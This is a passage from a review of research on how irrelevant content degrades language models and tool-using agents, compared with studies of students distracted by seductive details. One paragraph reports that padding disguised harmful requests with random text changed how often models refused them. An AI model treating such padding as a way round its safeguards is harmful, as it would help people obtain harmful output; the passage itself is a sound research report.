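2. Some heads copy words from the irrelevant sentence to the last position, where the model forms its answer. They do this even when nothing in the question matches the sentence.
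3. Other heads look for text that could answer the question. They pay a lot of attention to the names of cities and very little to the computers, so the model does partly select by relevance.
4. A further group, which the paper calls intrusion heads, shifts some attention from the question to the irrelevant sentence. These heads now write more about computers and contribute less towards "Berlin".

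The last step accounts for much of the lost support for "Berlin". The heads pass on less information from the question, rather than evidence against "Berlin" from the words about computers. A head's attention always adds up to 100%, so if 20% goes to the words about computers, only 80% is left for everything else. Blocking attention to those words makes the head spread that 20% over the remaining words, which increases their weight by a quarter.

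Blocking about ten intrusion heads per model, roughly 1% of the total, so that they could not read the context from the last position recovered 57% of the accuracy lost to distractors, averaged over four tasks. The recovery was 58.5% on GSM-IC and 57.3% on GSM-DC. Blocking the heads also largely preserved the benefit of helpful context. The heads had been chosen using simple factual questions, so the same heads seem to carry interference in quite different tasks.

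In another experiment, the researchers replaced the model's internal state at the last position with the state from a run without the distractor. This recovered 97.6% of the loss, which shows that most of the harm passes through that position. The method requires first running the same problem without the distractor, so it can't serve as a remedy.

None of the 20 heads with the highest intrusion scores belonged to the entrainment group. The wrong word becoming more likely and the right word becoming less likely therefore seem to be at least partly separate effects. This may be why the GSM-IC results include both the answer that used the neighbor's 10 and the one that didn't.

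### Where a calculation goes wrong

Solving a word problem requires a plan as well as an answer. In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) examined how Llama-3.3-70B, a larger model with 80 layers, gets from the story to the answer. In one of their problems, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns (16 − 3 − 4) × $2 = $18 a day.

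The researchers identified four stages by examining the model's internal state just before it answers. By layer 22, they could no longer read names and other story words such as "ducks" from that state, but they could read the types of operation. By layer 36, the state contained a plan to subtract twice and then multiply. The numbers from the problem appeared at layer 40, and the answer near the last layer.

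Irrelevant clauses cause errors mainly at the planning stage, which corresponds to step 3 of the elevator problem, choosing the quantities and the operation. Some attention heads that process the irrelevant clause make a wrong plan more likely, while others make it less likely. Strengthening the second group corrected about half of the failures that the irrelevant clauses had caused.

These results also complicate Strohmaier and colleagues' claim that a model's process differs entirely from a student's. The model seems to reduce a story to a plan before it calculates, rather than going straight from keywords to an answer. This doesn't prove that it forms a situation model, because it could plan to subtract and multiply without representing the ducks or the market.

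### Distraction, disruption or diversion?

Harp and Mayer's three explanations for the harm done by seductive details give a way to compare these mechanisms with people's difficulties.

The intrusion heads most resemble distraction. Their attention to the computers leaves less for Germany, just as a student who spends time on the swimmers has less left for the ice crystals. But a distracted student may never take in the explanation, whereas the model has processed every word of the question. It still holds the facts about Germany but doesn't fully use them when it answers. Text also doesn't have to be interesting to draw a head's attention, as details supposedly must be to distract a student.

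A different experiment by Gupta and colleagues provides evidence for **disruption**. It changed the order of sentences without adding any. When the sentences within each maths problem were shuffled, the average accuracy of five small and medium-sized models fell from 89.5% to 76.3%. When sentences from different problems were mixed together, it fell to 55.1%. The models evidently depend on related steps being close together and in order. However, shuffling is much harsher than interrupting an explanation with a picture of a beach. GSM-DC mixes distractors among the relevant sentences, so some of the harm could come from separating the steps, but the test wasn't designed to measure that.

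The planning failures look more like **diversion**, in which a student organizes the lesson around the wrong idea. A model that settles on the wrong plan can do all its arithmetic correctly and still get the wrong answer. Qwen3-4B's reasoning about the user's bad mood also fits diversion. Entrainment doesn't fit, because a random word like "Promotion" doesn't give the model a wrong idea to organize its reasoning around.

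No single explanation covers all the results, and the studies of internal mechanisms used different tasks and mostly small models. Harp and Mayer's test of placement would be easy to repeat with models. GSM-IC always puts its irrelevant sentence just before the question, so moving that sentence to the start of the problem would show whether models, like people, are more easily misled when it comes first.

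## How much do irrelevant tool outputs harm agents?

Irrelevant text lowers agents' scores in most published tests, with losses ranging from a point or two to more than half of the score. Text that resembles the task causes the largest losses. Some headline figures overstate the problem because they use an unusual kind of average or combine the effects of irrelevant text with those of false and missing information.

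### Seven models and three kinds of added text

The broadest test is NoisyBench, which Lee and colleagues built from 11 existing datasets with 2,766 questions and tasks. Three of the datasets contain questions about documents, three test reasoning in math, science and logic, and three test alignment, for example whether social stereotypes sway a model's answers. The last two are τ-bench's simulated shop and airline.

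Seven models from 2025 attempted everything under four conditions. In one, they saw no added text. In the others, they first read 100 random documents, 20 random chatbot conversations or an on-topic distractor. For most datasets, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the on-topic distractors, with instructions to make the problem harder without changing the answer. This table averages the published scores over the seven models:

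| Tasks | No added text | Random documents | Random chats | On-topic distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about documents | 69.3 | 61.7 | 61.9 | 40.0 |
| Reasoning | 62.6 | 53.3 | 54.6 | 49.8 |
| Alignment | 84.9 | 72.9 | 68.0 | 66.7 |
| Shop | 55.2 | 44.2 | 33.6 | 20.5 |
| Airline | 47.8 | 37.7 | 37.1 | 37.5 |

For most of the datasets, a question counts as solved if any of several attempts, often eight, is right, so these scores don't show how often a single attempt succeeds. With eight attempts, a model that solves a question half the time would almost always get credit for it, and one that solves it a fifth of the time would get credit in 83% of cases. The measure can therefore hide a large loss of reliability. The shop and airline tasks require every attempt to succeed, so small losses look bigger there.

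Lee and colleagues also put the added text, usually more than 12,000 tokens, before the question. In a real agent run, the request normally comes first and the tool outputs follow. When the researchers moved the random chats after the question, scores fell further, apparently because models tended to answer the last message. NoisyBench is therefore good evidence that a cluttered context harms models, but less direct evidence of how much harm a customer lookup full of irrelevant details would do.

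Random text didn't lower every score. In a separate test, the researchers gave models harmful requests disguised to get past their safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 38% of these requests without added text and 49% with random documents, possibly because irrelevant text sometimes disrupts the disguise as well as ordinary tasks. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, refusals fell from 82% to 76%.

### The 80% headline

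The abstract of the NoisyBench paper reports a drop of up to 80% in "state-of-the-art models". That figure comes from one small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and depends on how Lee and colleagues averaged its scores. They used the harmonic mean, which for 11 scores is

harmonic mean = 11 ÷ (1/score₁ + 1/score₂ + … + 1/score₁₁)

A score close to zero has a large reciprocal, so it can greatly lower the harmonic mean. With on-topic distractors, this model scored 0.8 on the shop tasks. The reciprocal of 0.8 is 1.25, which is most of the 1.74 total for all 11 scores. The harmonic mean is therefore 11 / 1.74, or 6.3, although the other ten scores average 29.

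The same model scored only 10.2 on the shop tasks even without added text, so it was already poor at them. Its ordinary mean over all 11 datasets fell from 48.5 to 26.8, a loss of about 45%, which is severe but much smaller than 80%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model tested, lost 38% by the harmonic mean and 29% by the ordinary mean when given on-topic distractors.

In another headline claim, Lee and colleagues overstate how much random text harmed models on a test of social stereotypes. They cite the test as evidence that even random text can make a model misaligned. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 94.0 to 60.5 on it, and DeepSeek-R1 fell from 93.0 to 33.7, but the paper's results show that both low scores came from on-topic distractors. With random documents, the two models scored 90.0 and 87.0, and with random chats they scored 84.0 and 85.0.

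### On-topic text did more harm than random text

Across all 11 datasets, the seven models lost an average of 10 points with random documents, 12 with random chats and 21 with on-topic distractors. Length doesn't explain the difference, because the random chats were the longest of the three. This pattern fits the first prediction.

Some of the on-topic text may also have been false, which can mislead a model even when it judges relevance correctly. The three document datasets came with their own distractors, but for the others, the instructions for one quality check asked for text that was "factually false" as well as unrelated to the answer. Without the document datasets, where on-topic distractors did some of their worst damage, the average loss from on-topic text falls to 17 points, and the losses from random documents and random chats become 11 and 13 points. On-topic text still did more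 harm, but by a smaller margin.

The airline tasks are an exception, since each of the three kinds of text lowered scores by about ten points. On the shop tasks, on-topic distractors lowered scores by 35 points and random documents by 11. The published results don't show why such similar tasks gave such different results.

In a smaller but cleaner comparison, *Are Tools All We Need?* added two kinds of irrelevant sentences to math problems, such as one about Natalia, who sells hair clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. Some gave background, such as the fact that shops often sell clips in bulk. Others described someone else doing the same thing, such as Marcus, who sold clips to different customers last summer. Three models working without tools lost an average of 2.5 points with the background sentences and 6.1 points with the sentences about similar people. The published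 examples contain no numbers, so sentences about similar people seem to hurt performance even when they don't include another number the model could add by mistake.

The first prediction therefore holds on average, and the distinction between background and similar items also seems to matter. Lee and colleagues also found that accuracy fell steadily as the added text became more similar to the question. But they pooled all three kinds of text for this analysis, so the most similar group probably consists mainly of on-topic distractors, and this trend may be largely the same result.

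### Do tools make models easier to distract?

Lee and colleagues also gave models tools such as a document retriever and a calculator, and compared them with the same models working alone. The models with tools did better when no distracting text was added, but worse when any of the three kinds of distractor was present.

The researchers suggest that agents trust what they find in their context, carry early mistakes into later steps, and bring in more irrelevant text by running searches based on those mistakes. This is plausible, but the comparison shows only that the order of the final scores reversed, not which of these problems was responsible.

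*Are Tools All We Need?* gives a reason for caution, because tools lowered accuracy even without distractors. GPT-4.1-mini solved 93.2% of the original math problems without tools but only 75.4% with a calculator. Adding distractors lowered its score without tools to about 90% and left its calculator score slightly higher, at 76% to 78%, so the gap shrank. Two Qwen3 models also did much worse with the calculator on the original problems, and distractors did not noticeably widen the gap.

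The paper calls this loss a "tool-use tax" and breaks it down by adding one part of the tool-using process at a time. These are GPT-4.1-mini's scores, averaged over the original problems and four versions with added sentences:

| Set-up | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Reasons without tools | 90.7% |
| Writes in the format for tool calls, but has no tool | 86.8% |
| Calls a dummy calculator that does no calculation | 48.8% |
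| Calls a working calculator | 76.6% |
| Calls a working calculator, with the added sentences removed | 76.0% |

Most of the damage appears when the model starts calling a tool, and a working calculator undoes only part of it. The dummy calculator may exaggerate the harm from calling tools, because a model could also go wrong by relying on its useless reply. In the last row, which doesn't depend on the dummy, removing every distractor made no real difference to the agent's score. The larger Qwen3 model gained four points from the same change, and the smaller one gained less than half a point.

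In this experiment, the agents' main problem was using the calculator at all. About 95% of the problems that the working calculator rescued for GPT-4.1-mini were ones the model could already solve without it, so the tool's drawbacks affected a model that rarely needed it. An agent that has to look up a customer's order can't avoid using a tool.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. NoisyBench usually added thousands of tokens, while *Are Tools All We Need?* added 22 sentences, and heavier clutter may make tools harmful rather than helpful. But anyone who compares an agent with a bare model only on cluttered input could easily blame the clutter for a loss that also occurs without it.

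### Irrelevant, false and missing outputs

Unlike those two studies, Wang and colleagues' AgentNoiseBench put the distractors mainly into tool outputs. They had a language model rewrite what the tools returned, and tuned its instructions to make OpenAI's o3 fail as often as possible while leaving each task solvable. They then used the same instructions to test all the other models. This noise is probably more disruptive than what an ordinary database would return.

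Their headline figure is an average accuracy drop of 20.8%, which covers several kinds of noise in both users' messages and tool outputs. The detailed results separate the kinds. This table averages them over 16 models on shop tasks and 14 models on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from different articles:

| Tool output | Shop | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 72.0% | 34.9% |
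| Redundant information | 64.8% | 32.5% |
| Misleading hints | 51.9% | 32.5% |
| False values | 47.7% | 28.9% |
| Missing information | 38.8% | 32.9% |
| Failed call | 31.7% | 20.4% |

Of these types of tool noise, redundant information is the most similar to irrelevant content. It lowered scores by 7 points on the shopping tasks, while failed calls lowered them by 40. On HotpotQA and a set of delivery tasks, redundant information lowered scores by only about 2 points. An overall score for tool noise therefore mostly reflects problems other than irrelevance.

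The published example suggests why redundant information did so little harm. An agent looks up a reservation to find out how many suitcases a passenger can bring. The redundant record adds a user ID, a log number and the time of booking in two formats. These details are off-topic, and none could be mistaken for a number of suitcases. A record that also listed the passenger's other bookings, each with its own baggage allowance, would be a harder test. The redundant record also leaves out a field that the clean one contains, the number of bags that cost extra. If other redundant records also left out fields, some of the seven-point drop could come from missing information.

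Two other columns in the results look like copying errors, so they provide little evidence about the effect of irrelevant outputs. On a set of tasks about in-store services, all 16 models have exactly the same score with redundant information as with clean outputs. On the airline tasks, 15 of the 16 scores for redundant tool outputs are identical to those for redundant user messages.

The seven-point loss in the shop is much smaller than the 35-point loss from on-topic distractors in NoisyBench's shop. The kind and amount of text are likely reasons. Scoring also matters, because Wang and colleagues averaged over single attempts while Lee and colleagues required repeated success. If attempts were independent, a drop in an agent's success rate from 72% to 65% would lower its chance of succeeding four times in a row from 27% to 18%. That is a relative loss of a third, compared with a tenth on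 single attempts.

Wang and colleagues also varied when the noise arrived, and for most models it did more harm in the middle of a task than at the beginning or end. The researchers suggest that agents are still cautious at the start and have few decisions left at the end, but in the middle they act confidently on whatever they have gathered. This result pools all kinds of noise, so irrelevant content alone might follow a different pattern.

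### Newer models and professional work

Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*, tested ten more recent models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. APEX-Agents covers work in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and Toolathlon covers long jobs across everyday software. They altered the user's request, the written procedure, the earlier conversation or the tool descriptions. In each place they removed information, added redundant information or made something incorrect, making 12 altered versions of each task.

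The average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon, relative losses of 21.8% and 26.4%. As with AgentNoiseBench, these figures combine several kinds of fault, and only four of the 12 versions contain redundant information. The researchers also compared the effects of redundant, missing and incorrect information on five of the models. Redundant information did the most harm on APEX-Agents, while missing information did the most on Toolathlon, mainly because removing something from the user's request was so damaging.

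The APEX-Agents result is surprising because redundancy was the mildest problem in AgentNoiseBench. The added material may explain the difference. Wang and colleagues' example adds a few database fields, while Xu and colleagues added at least 300 words of backstory to a request or of unrelated tutorials to a procedure. They also added old conversation threads and nonexistent tools. Long instructions about a different job might be harder to ignore than a log number, because an agent expects instructions to apply to it. One of Xu and colleagues' examples also introduces a conflict by leaving an outdated review process next to the current one, so the agent has to decide which procedure is in force.

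The study shows that irrelevant text can still be a serious problem for recent models doing difficult work. It doesn't measure the harm from irrelevant search results or records, because none of the changes it tests affects what a tool returns during the task. The earlier conversation comes closest, since it stays in the context much as an old tool output would.

Agents can also use more tokens on altered tasks even when they succeed. One model, Hunyuan-3-High, used 73% more on average in its successful runs. The median hardly changed, so a few very long runs account for the increase. Successful runs used the most tokens when tool descriptions were incorrect, so redundant text may not be the main cause.

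### Does it matter that the agent asked for the text?

The second prediction was that irrelevant content does more harm when an agent thinks it is relevant, and that agents might too readily assume tool outputs are relevant because they requested them. Wang and colleagues' overall comparison of tool noise with user noise can't settle this, because their tool noise included failed calls.

Comparing redundant information alone removes that problem, and the difference disappears. For the 15 models with both results on the shop tasks, redundant information lowered scores by an average of 8.2 points in the user's messages and 7.1 points in the tool outputs. It did slightly more harm in the user's messages for 13 of the 15. This doesn't quite test the prediction, because the redundant text was different in the two places. In the published example, the redundant user message mostly repeats the request.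 Still, there is no sign here that agents are especially vulnerable to irrelevant text they have asked for.

In the shop, false values lowered the agents' performance by 24 points, more than three times as much as redundant information did. Xu and colleagues also examined 30 cases in which one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, succeeded at the original task and failed at an altered version. In 13 of them, its first visible mistake was to treat a corrupted value as correct and use it in later steps. In 27, it never flagged a possible problem, and it never raised the possibility that someone had altered its instructions, context or tools. Because the sample included only failures, it doesn't show how often the model detects a bad value and recovers.

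Trusting false content and failing to ignore irrelevant content are different errors, so this isn't evidence that agents also trust irrelevant content too much. If the record gives the kettle's price as $83 instead of $38, an agent that trusts the record will refund the wrong amount. If the record is accurate but also lists a $52 toaster, trusting it does no harm, because the agent only has to see that nobody asked about the toaster. An agent that believes any false price could still choose the right order every time.

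The evidence is better for the first half of the prediction, that harm comes from misjudging what matters. Lee and colleagues found that models reasoned for longer when the added text was more similar to the question, although longer distractors did not lead to longer answers. The models seem to have been working out whether the text was useful. When the researchers compared five answers to the same question with on-topic distractors, the longer answers were less accurate, though long reasoning could be a symptom of confusion as well as a cause. In Wang and colleagues' study, models that reason before they act often treated noise as a meaningful clue and built a logical-looking argument around it, much as a student might build an explanation of lightning around the injured swimmers.

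Agents can also dismiss relevant information as irrelevant. In one of Xu and colleagues' tasks, an agent had to calculate how much value an acquisition would add. The buyer's shares traded at 17.1 times earnings, it was paying 4.5 times earnings for the target, and the target earned $466 million (here "earnings" means profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization). The answer is (17.1 − 4.5) × 466, or about $5,872 million. The researchers removed the 17.1 from the earlier conversation but left it in a slide deck that the agent could open. The request included an instruction to hold the buyer's multiple constant, a clue that the calculation needed that number. The agent dismissed the instruction as irrelevant and answered 4.5 × 466, or $2,097 million, which is the price of the deal.

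Perceived relevance seems to matter to agents, as it does to students. There is no good evidence so far that a text becomes more dangerous because the agent requested it.

### Are more capable agents harmed less?

The NoisyBench results partly support the third prediction. By the ordinary mean, on-topic distractors lowered the scores of the four large models by 21% to 29% and those of the three small models by 36% to 45%. The losses were much closer in points, at 16 to 23 for the large models and 22 or 23 for the small ones, so much of the relative difference arises because the small models started with lower scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model, lost 23 points, the most of any of the seven, and gpt-oss-120b lost the fewest.

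Lee and colleagues also compared models within one family, Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, which avoids confusing the effect of size with other differences between families. Larger models generally lost less performance. The biggest improvement came between 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the models with 14 and 32 billion were almost equally robust.

Capability mattered even less in AgentNoiseBench's shop tasks. Redundant tool outputs lowered all 16 models' scores by 8% to 12% of their clean scores, although clean scores ranged from 57% to 85%. Models that reason before acting were no more robust to noise in general than those that don't, and in most settings they were somewhat less robust.

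Among the recent models in *AgentPerturb*, the more capable ones tended to lose less, but the link was weak and could be due to chance. On average, the three most capable models lost less than half as much as the other seven. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 4.4% on APEX-Agents and DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost 46.6%, although the two are almost equal on the capability index that Xu and colleagues used.

Some of that scatter arises because each model attempted the 25 original tasks only once, so a score of 25% on Toolathlon has a standard error of nearly nine points. A model that gets lucky on the original tasks will seem fragile because its altered runs are compared with an inflated baseline. On APEX-Agents, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest original score and the biggest loss, while Kimi-K3 had the lowest original score and the smallest loss. Luck is very unlikely to explain all of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's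 fall from 88 to 47, but it makes the rankings of the models unreliable.

The evidence fits a weaker version of the prediction, in which very small models are easier to distract but, above a certain size, general ability is a poor predictor of robustness. Even this version is uncertain, because none of these studies compared strong and weak models only on tasks that both could reliably complete without the distractor.

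## Do warnings and labels help?

Students usually learn more when someone tells them which parts of a lesson are irrelevant, and it may be enough to say that those parts belong to a different topic. A general instruction to ignore irrelevant information modestly helped language models from 2022, while another kind of prompt barely helped small models from 2025. Nobody appears to have published a test of agents whose tool outputs carry relevance labels, so the prediction that labels work better than warnings remains largely untested for agents.

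### Telling students what is irrelevant

In their lightning experiment, Kienitz and colleagues told one group that the lesson would contain photographs of the consequences of lightning, with captions that did not serve the learning objective and would not come up in the test. A red frame marked everything the students did need, so they did not have to work out for themselves whether the swimmers on the beach mattered.

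The group advised to treat the formation and the consequences of lightning as separate topics had the same red frame. These are the averages for all 248 participants:

| Version of the lesson | Recall, out of 9 | Transfer, out of 41 | Perceived relevance of the details, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No details | 2.56 | 27.30 | – |
| Details without a label | 1.77 | 26.38 | 3.49 |
| Details declared irrelevant | 2.48 | 26.39 | 2.61 |
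| Details declared a separate topic | 2.09 | 27.20 | 3.28 |

Students recalled 0.79 fewer main ideas when the details were included, and telling them the details were irrelevant raised recall by 0.71, about 90% of the loss. The frame alone probably doesn't explain this improvement, because the separate-topic group had the same frame and recalled fewer main ideas. But the difference between the two labeled groups is small enough that it could be due to chance.

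Students still estimated spending 17% of their time on details they knew to be irrelevant, compared with 22% in the group without a label. The instructions also revealed what the test would leave out, so part of the benefit could come from sensible exam preparation.

Labeling the details as irrelevant made no difference to transfer, but the details had not reliably lowered transfer in the first place. The transfer test was also imprecise, with a reliability of 0.56, where 1 is perfect.

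Eitel, Bender and Renkl had found the same pattern in 2019 with the lightning lesson and a red frame. Bender, Renkl and Eitel found it again in 2021 with a different subject and colored boxes around the irrelevant material. So the result doesn't depend on one lesson or one kind of marking.

### When the label gives only the topic

Labeling material as irrelevant usually lets students know both that it is about something else and that they don't need it. Wesenberg and colleagues tried to find out which matters. Their text on coral reefs had five digressions, each a paragraph of about 50 words. One group saw the digressions in gray boxes and learned that the boxes covered a separate topic. Another group also learned that the boxes were irrelevant to the learning objective and would not be on the test.

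| Version of the text | Transfer, out of 6 | Retention score | Share of digressions read |
|---|---|---|---|
| No digressions | 2.90 | 14.99 | – |
| Digressions without a label | 1.82 | 12.81 | – |
| Declared a separate topic | 2.96 | 14.95 | 86% |
| Declared a separate topic and irrelevant | 2.40 | 13.90 | 69% |

The topic label raised transfer scores by about 0.8 standard deviations, a large effect. Students who saw the label did as well as those who had seen no digressions, even though they reported reading most of the boxed text. The label may have stopped them from trying to fit the medical uses of coral into an explanation of how reefs grow. Distraction alone can't easily explain the result, because the label gave students no reason to skip the digressions.

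Declaring the boxes irrelevant as well seemed to make results slightly worse, though the drop from 2.96 to 2.40 was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055). The researchers recruited the 195 students through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They suggest that people who take part in many studies expect hidden attention checks and may have doubted that the boxes were irrelevant. If so, a label can fail because the reader doesn't believe it.

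The two studies seem to disagree about topic labels, since Kienitz and colleagues found no reliable benefit. Wesenberg and colleagues point out that captioned photographs already look different from the main text, so a label adds little. The digressions in their own study were ordinary paragraphs that a student could easily mistake for part of the explanation.

The wording may matter too, because advice to treat two topics separately could sound like a request to learn both. Students given this advice rated the lightning details almost as relevant as students who saw no label did, and spent more of their time on them than any other group.

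The two studies' results also differ less than they seem to. In both, the topic label raised average scores on both tests, but only the gain in transfer from the coral text was statistically reliable. Kienitz and colleagues' comparison of recall had little chance of detecting a modest benefit. Topic labels probably help, but how much is uncertain, and Wesenberg and colleagues call for a replication.

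Students also found the text just as interesting when the digressions were labeled as when they were not. This gives a teacher a reason to label an entertaining passage instead of deleting it, but that reason doesn't obviously apply to an agent's developer.

### Bold type, numbering and questions

Other ways of guiding readers have worked less well. In the experiments that Wesenberg and colleagues review, printing keywords in bold or italics did not significantly reduce the harm from seductive details. Neither did numbering the sentences that described the steps of a process.

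These marks draw attention to important material without explaining what the digressions are for. A student can see that "ice crystals" is in bold and still think the swimmers help to explain lightning. The red frame also marked important material, but the instructions explained what the frame meant and described the material outside it.

Lists of general objectives have not protected students either, and Tislar and Steelman found more harm with them. Specific questions look more promising. In a 2019 experiment by McCrudden, students recalled more of a text's main ideas when they were given questions about those ideas in advance and asked to focus on them. In a 2024 study of listening comprehension, seeing the test items in advance reduced the harm from decorative pictures.

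A question can help even though it doesn't label anything in the text, because it gives the reader something to check each sentence against. A customer who quotes an order number helps the agent in the same way. An instruction like "Process this refund accurately" is closer to a general objective.

### "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information"

Shi and colleagues used GSM-IC, their math problems with one added irrelevant sentence, to test their general warning and a worked example that contained a distractor. In the example, Elsa has 5 apples, Anna has 2 more than Elsa, and Liz has 4 peaches. The solution adds Elsa's and Anna's apples and never mentions the peaches.

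A third remedy was majority voting, in which the model answers the same problem 20 times and the most common answer wins. These are the results for OpenAI's code-davinci-002 when it reasoned step by step:

| Prompt | Altered problems solved | Original problems solved with every added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary worked example | 72.4% | 6% |
| Ordinary example and warning | 77.8% | 15% |
| Example with a distractor | 76.8% | 14% |
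| Example with a distractor, and warning | 78.1% | 17% |
| Ordinary example and majority vote | 88.1% | 30% |

The model had solved 95% of the original problems, so the warning recovered 5.4 of the 22.6 points lost, about a quarter. The warning helped less with other prompting methods and another OpenAI model, adding between 0.4 and 3.1 points.

The gain came from the warning itself. The full instruction began with "Solve grade school math problems", but that sentence made no significant difference on its own. The warning also did not clearly hurt performance on ordinary problems. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points with one prompting method and rose slightly with the two others, so there is little sign that the warning led models to ignore numbers they needed.

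Shi and colleagues then tried the warning on questions about football reports, which naturally contain many details that a given question doesn't need. The warning raised scores by 1.0 to 2.6 points. These reports resemble tool outputs more than a math problem with one irrelevant sentence does, but without a version of each report that leaves out the unneeded details, we can't tell how much of the harm the warning removed.

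The worked example helped almost as much as the warning, and combining them added little. More examples were not always better. Four longer examples without distractors raised accuracy on ordinary problems from 60.3% to 66.3%, but lowered it from 70.8% to 69.4% on the longer problems with distractors.

A recent experiment supports showing models examples of unimportant material. *Token Optimization and Context Window Management in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (2026) tested how well models judged the importance of workplace messages. The models' ratings agreed better with people's when half the items in the prompt were unimportant messages from the same field than when every item was important. Agreement rose by 0.077 on the paper's measure, or about half a standard deviation. However, the experiment tested judgments of relevance, and a model that rates messages well might still make mistakes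 when it acts on them.

Majority voting gave the largest gains, but much of the improvement was not specific to problems with distractors. When the model had no worked example, voting raised its score from 29.0% to 64.3% on the altered problems and from 44% to 76% on the originals, which contain no distractor. Voting fails when a distractor misleads the model most of the time, because the wrong answer then wins. Even the best combination of methods solved every version of only 45% of the original problems.

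A refund agent could draft 20 refund calls and carry out the most common one. That would take far more computation than adding a sentence to the instructions, and it would not help if the most common call refunded the toaster by mistake.

### Prompts for newer models

Lee and colleagues tested models with long stretches of irrelevant text in NoisyBench and concluded that prompting rarely improves robustness. For Qwen3-4B, the published average fell by 2.7% with random documents and by 6.2% with random chats, but rose by 2.0% with on-topic distractors.

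Those figures are again harmonic means, which exaggerate changes in very low scores. Ordinary averages of the same 11 scores give a calmer picture:

| Change due to the prompt, in points | Random documents | Random chats | On-topic distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0 | −0.2 | +1.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | +3.5 | −3.2 | +6.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | +0.3 | +0.4 | +0.6 |

The prompt made almost no difference for the two Qwen models. The DeepSeek model's 6.4-point gain came entirely from the three alignment tests, and its other scores fell slightly on average. Its score on the airline tasks with on-topic distractors dropped from 22 to 10. The prompt helped two of the three models on the shop tasks, but only one on the airline tasks, and that one very slightly.

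These results don't contradict Shi and colleagues, because Lee and colleagues' prompt did not warn models to ignore anything. It used a format designed to help models find and use information in a large collection of documents. Lee and colleagues also had Gemini 3 repeatedly revise the prompt, with limited gains. The results show that this kind of prompt does not reliably fix the problem in small models. Direct warnings have a mixed record too, and did not reliably help in Shaw and colleagues' study of emotional stories.

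Warnings may have less room to help larger and newer models, at least when the irrelevant text is random. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, placed about 10,000 tokens of made-up words before questions from four benchmarks. GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by no more than 0.9 points on any benchmark.

Individual answers were less stable. On one benchmark, GPT-5.4 lost only 2.1 points overall, but 26 points on the tenth of questions where the made-up words did the most harm. Other questions became easier. With the made-up words added, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 8.5 points higher on a set of difficult science questions.

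The made-up words gave no useful advice, yet they added more points than the warning ever added to the share of altered problems solved in Shi and colleagues' tests. A one-sentence warning is much shorter and should disturb a model less, but a small gain could still come from the added text rather than its meaning. A tester should therefore compare the warning with a neutral sentence of the same length, much as Shi and colleagues tested the first half of their instruction alone.

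### Reliability labels on search results

The nearest test of labeled tool outputs concerns false content. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, altered search results so that they supported a plausible wrong answer, such as a former German chancellor when the question was about the current one. Without any guidance, six models adopted the false answer 75.4% of the time on average. The researchers then tried three instructions:

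| Instruction | Correct answers with true results | False answers adopted with false results |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 75.4% |
| Compare results with what you know | 90.9% | 67.6% |
| Check conflicting results with more tool calls | 94.2% | 70.0% |
| Report conflicts to the user | 93.3% | 72.0% |

Telling agents to compare results with their own knowledge prevented the most errors but made them less accurate when the results were true. Asking them to check conflicts did not reduce that accuracy in search. Warnings about irrelevant content could involve the same trade-off, since an overly suspicious agent might dismiss a line it needs.

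Yang and colleagues also attached labels to the false search results and told the agents to take the labels into account. Agents adopted the false answer 70.3% of the time when the results' reliability was labeled "Low" and 74.9% when it was labeled "High". The rate was lower with "Low" for all six models. With labels that named a source, such as Reuters or Reddit, the average rate ranged from 71.1% to 72.4%, so the choice of source made little difference.

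Agents evidently respond to a label's meaning, but only slightly. This may be because an agent that distrusts a false result still has to remember the right answer or find it elsewhere. A relevance label on a customer record should be easier to use, and so have a larger effect, because the relevant item is in the same record as the irrelevant one. The experiment doesn't test this.

An agent can notice a problem with a tool's output and still use it. When two Qwen models adopted a false result from a calculator, their written reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% of cases for one model and 96% for the other. The reasoning often included the correct value, but the models still gave the user the wrong one. A warning that only makes an agent notice suspicious content may therefore not change its final answer.

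### Who knows what is irrelevant?

The labels in the student experiments came from researchers who already knew which passages were irrelevant. A general warning doesn't give a model that information. Suppose a customer asks for a refund on "the kitchen thing that came on Tuesday", meaning the kettle, but the agent thinks they mean the toaster. If it has been instructed to ignore irrelevant orders, it will ignore the kettle order and refund $52 for the wrong item.

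A heading such as "Other orders on this account" would help the agent more, but adding it requires knowing which order the customer means. If the customer quotes order 4417, the lookup software can show that order first and list the rest under the heading, but this is when the agent needs the heading least, because the order number already identifies the right order. If the customer only mentions something for the kitchen, the software can't determine which orders belong under the heading.

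Topic labels avoid part of this problem. A shop's software can put the points under "Loyalty program" and the three days under "Shipping estimate for order 4431" whatever the customer wants. The coral experiment suggests that such labels could help even if nothing is marked as irrelevant. But they would do less to separate the toaster from the kettle, because both belong under "Delivered orders".

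The evidence on people fits prediction 4, although these studies did not directly compare an irrelevance label with a general warning to ignore irrelevant information. Published tests on models cover warnings and reliability labels, but apparently not relevance labels. A good test of relevance labels would also put the kettle under the wrong heading in some runs. Yang and colleagues' agents were more likely to accept false results labeled "High" than the same results labeled "Low", so a mistaken relevance label could do harm too.

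Even a correct label may not remove all the interference, because the labeled sentence is still in the context and the model still processes it. Kukreja and colleagues studied small models and blocked the middle-layer attention heads from directly reading an unrelated sentence at the point where the model forms its answer. This hardly helped, but replacing those heads' output with their output from a run without the sentence restored between 41% and 90% of the lost support. The researchers did not test labels, and a model trained to follow instructions might make better use of one.

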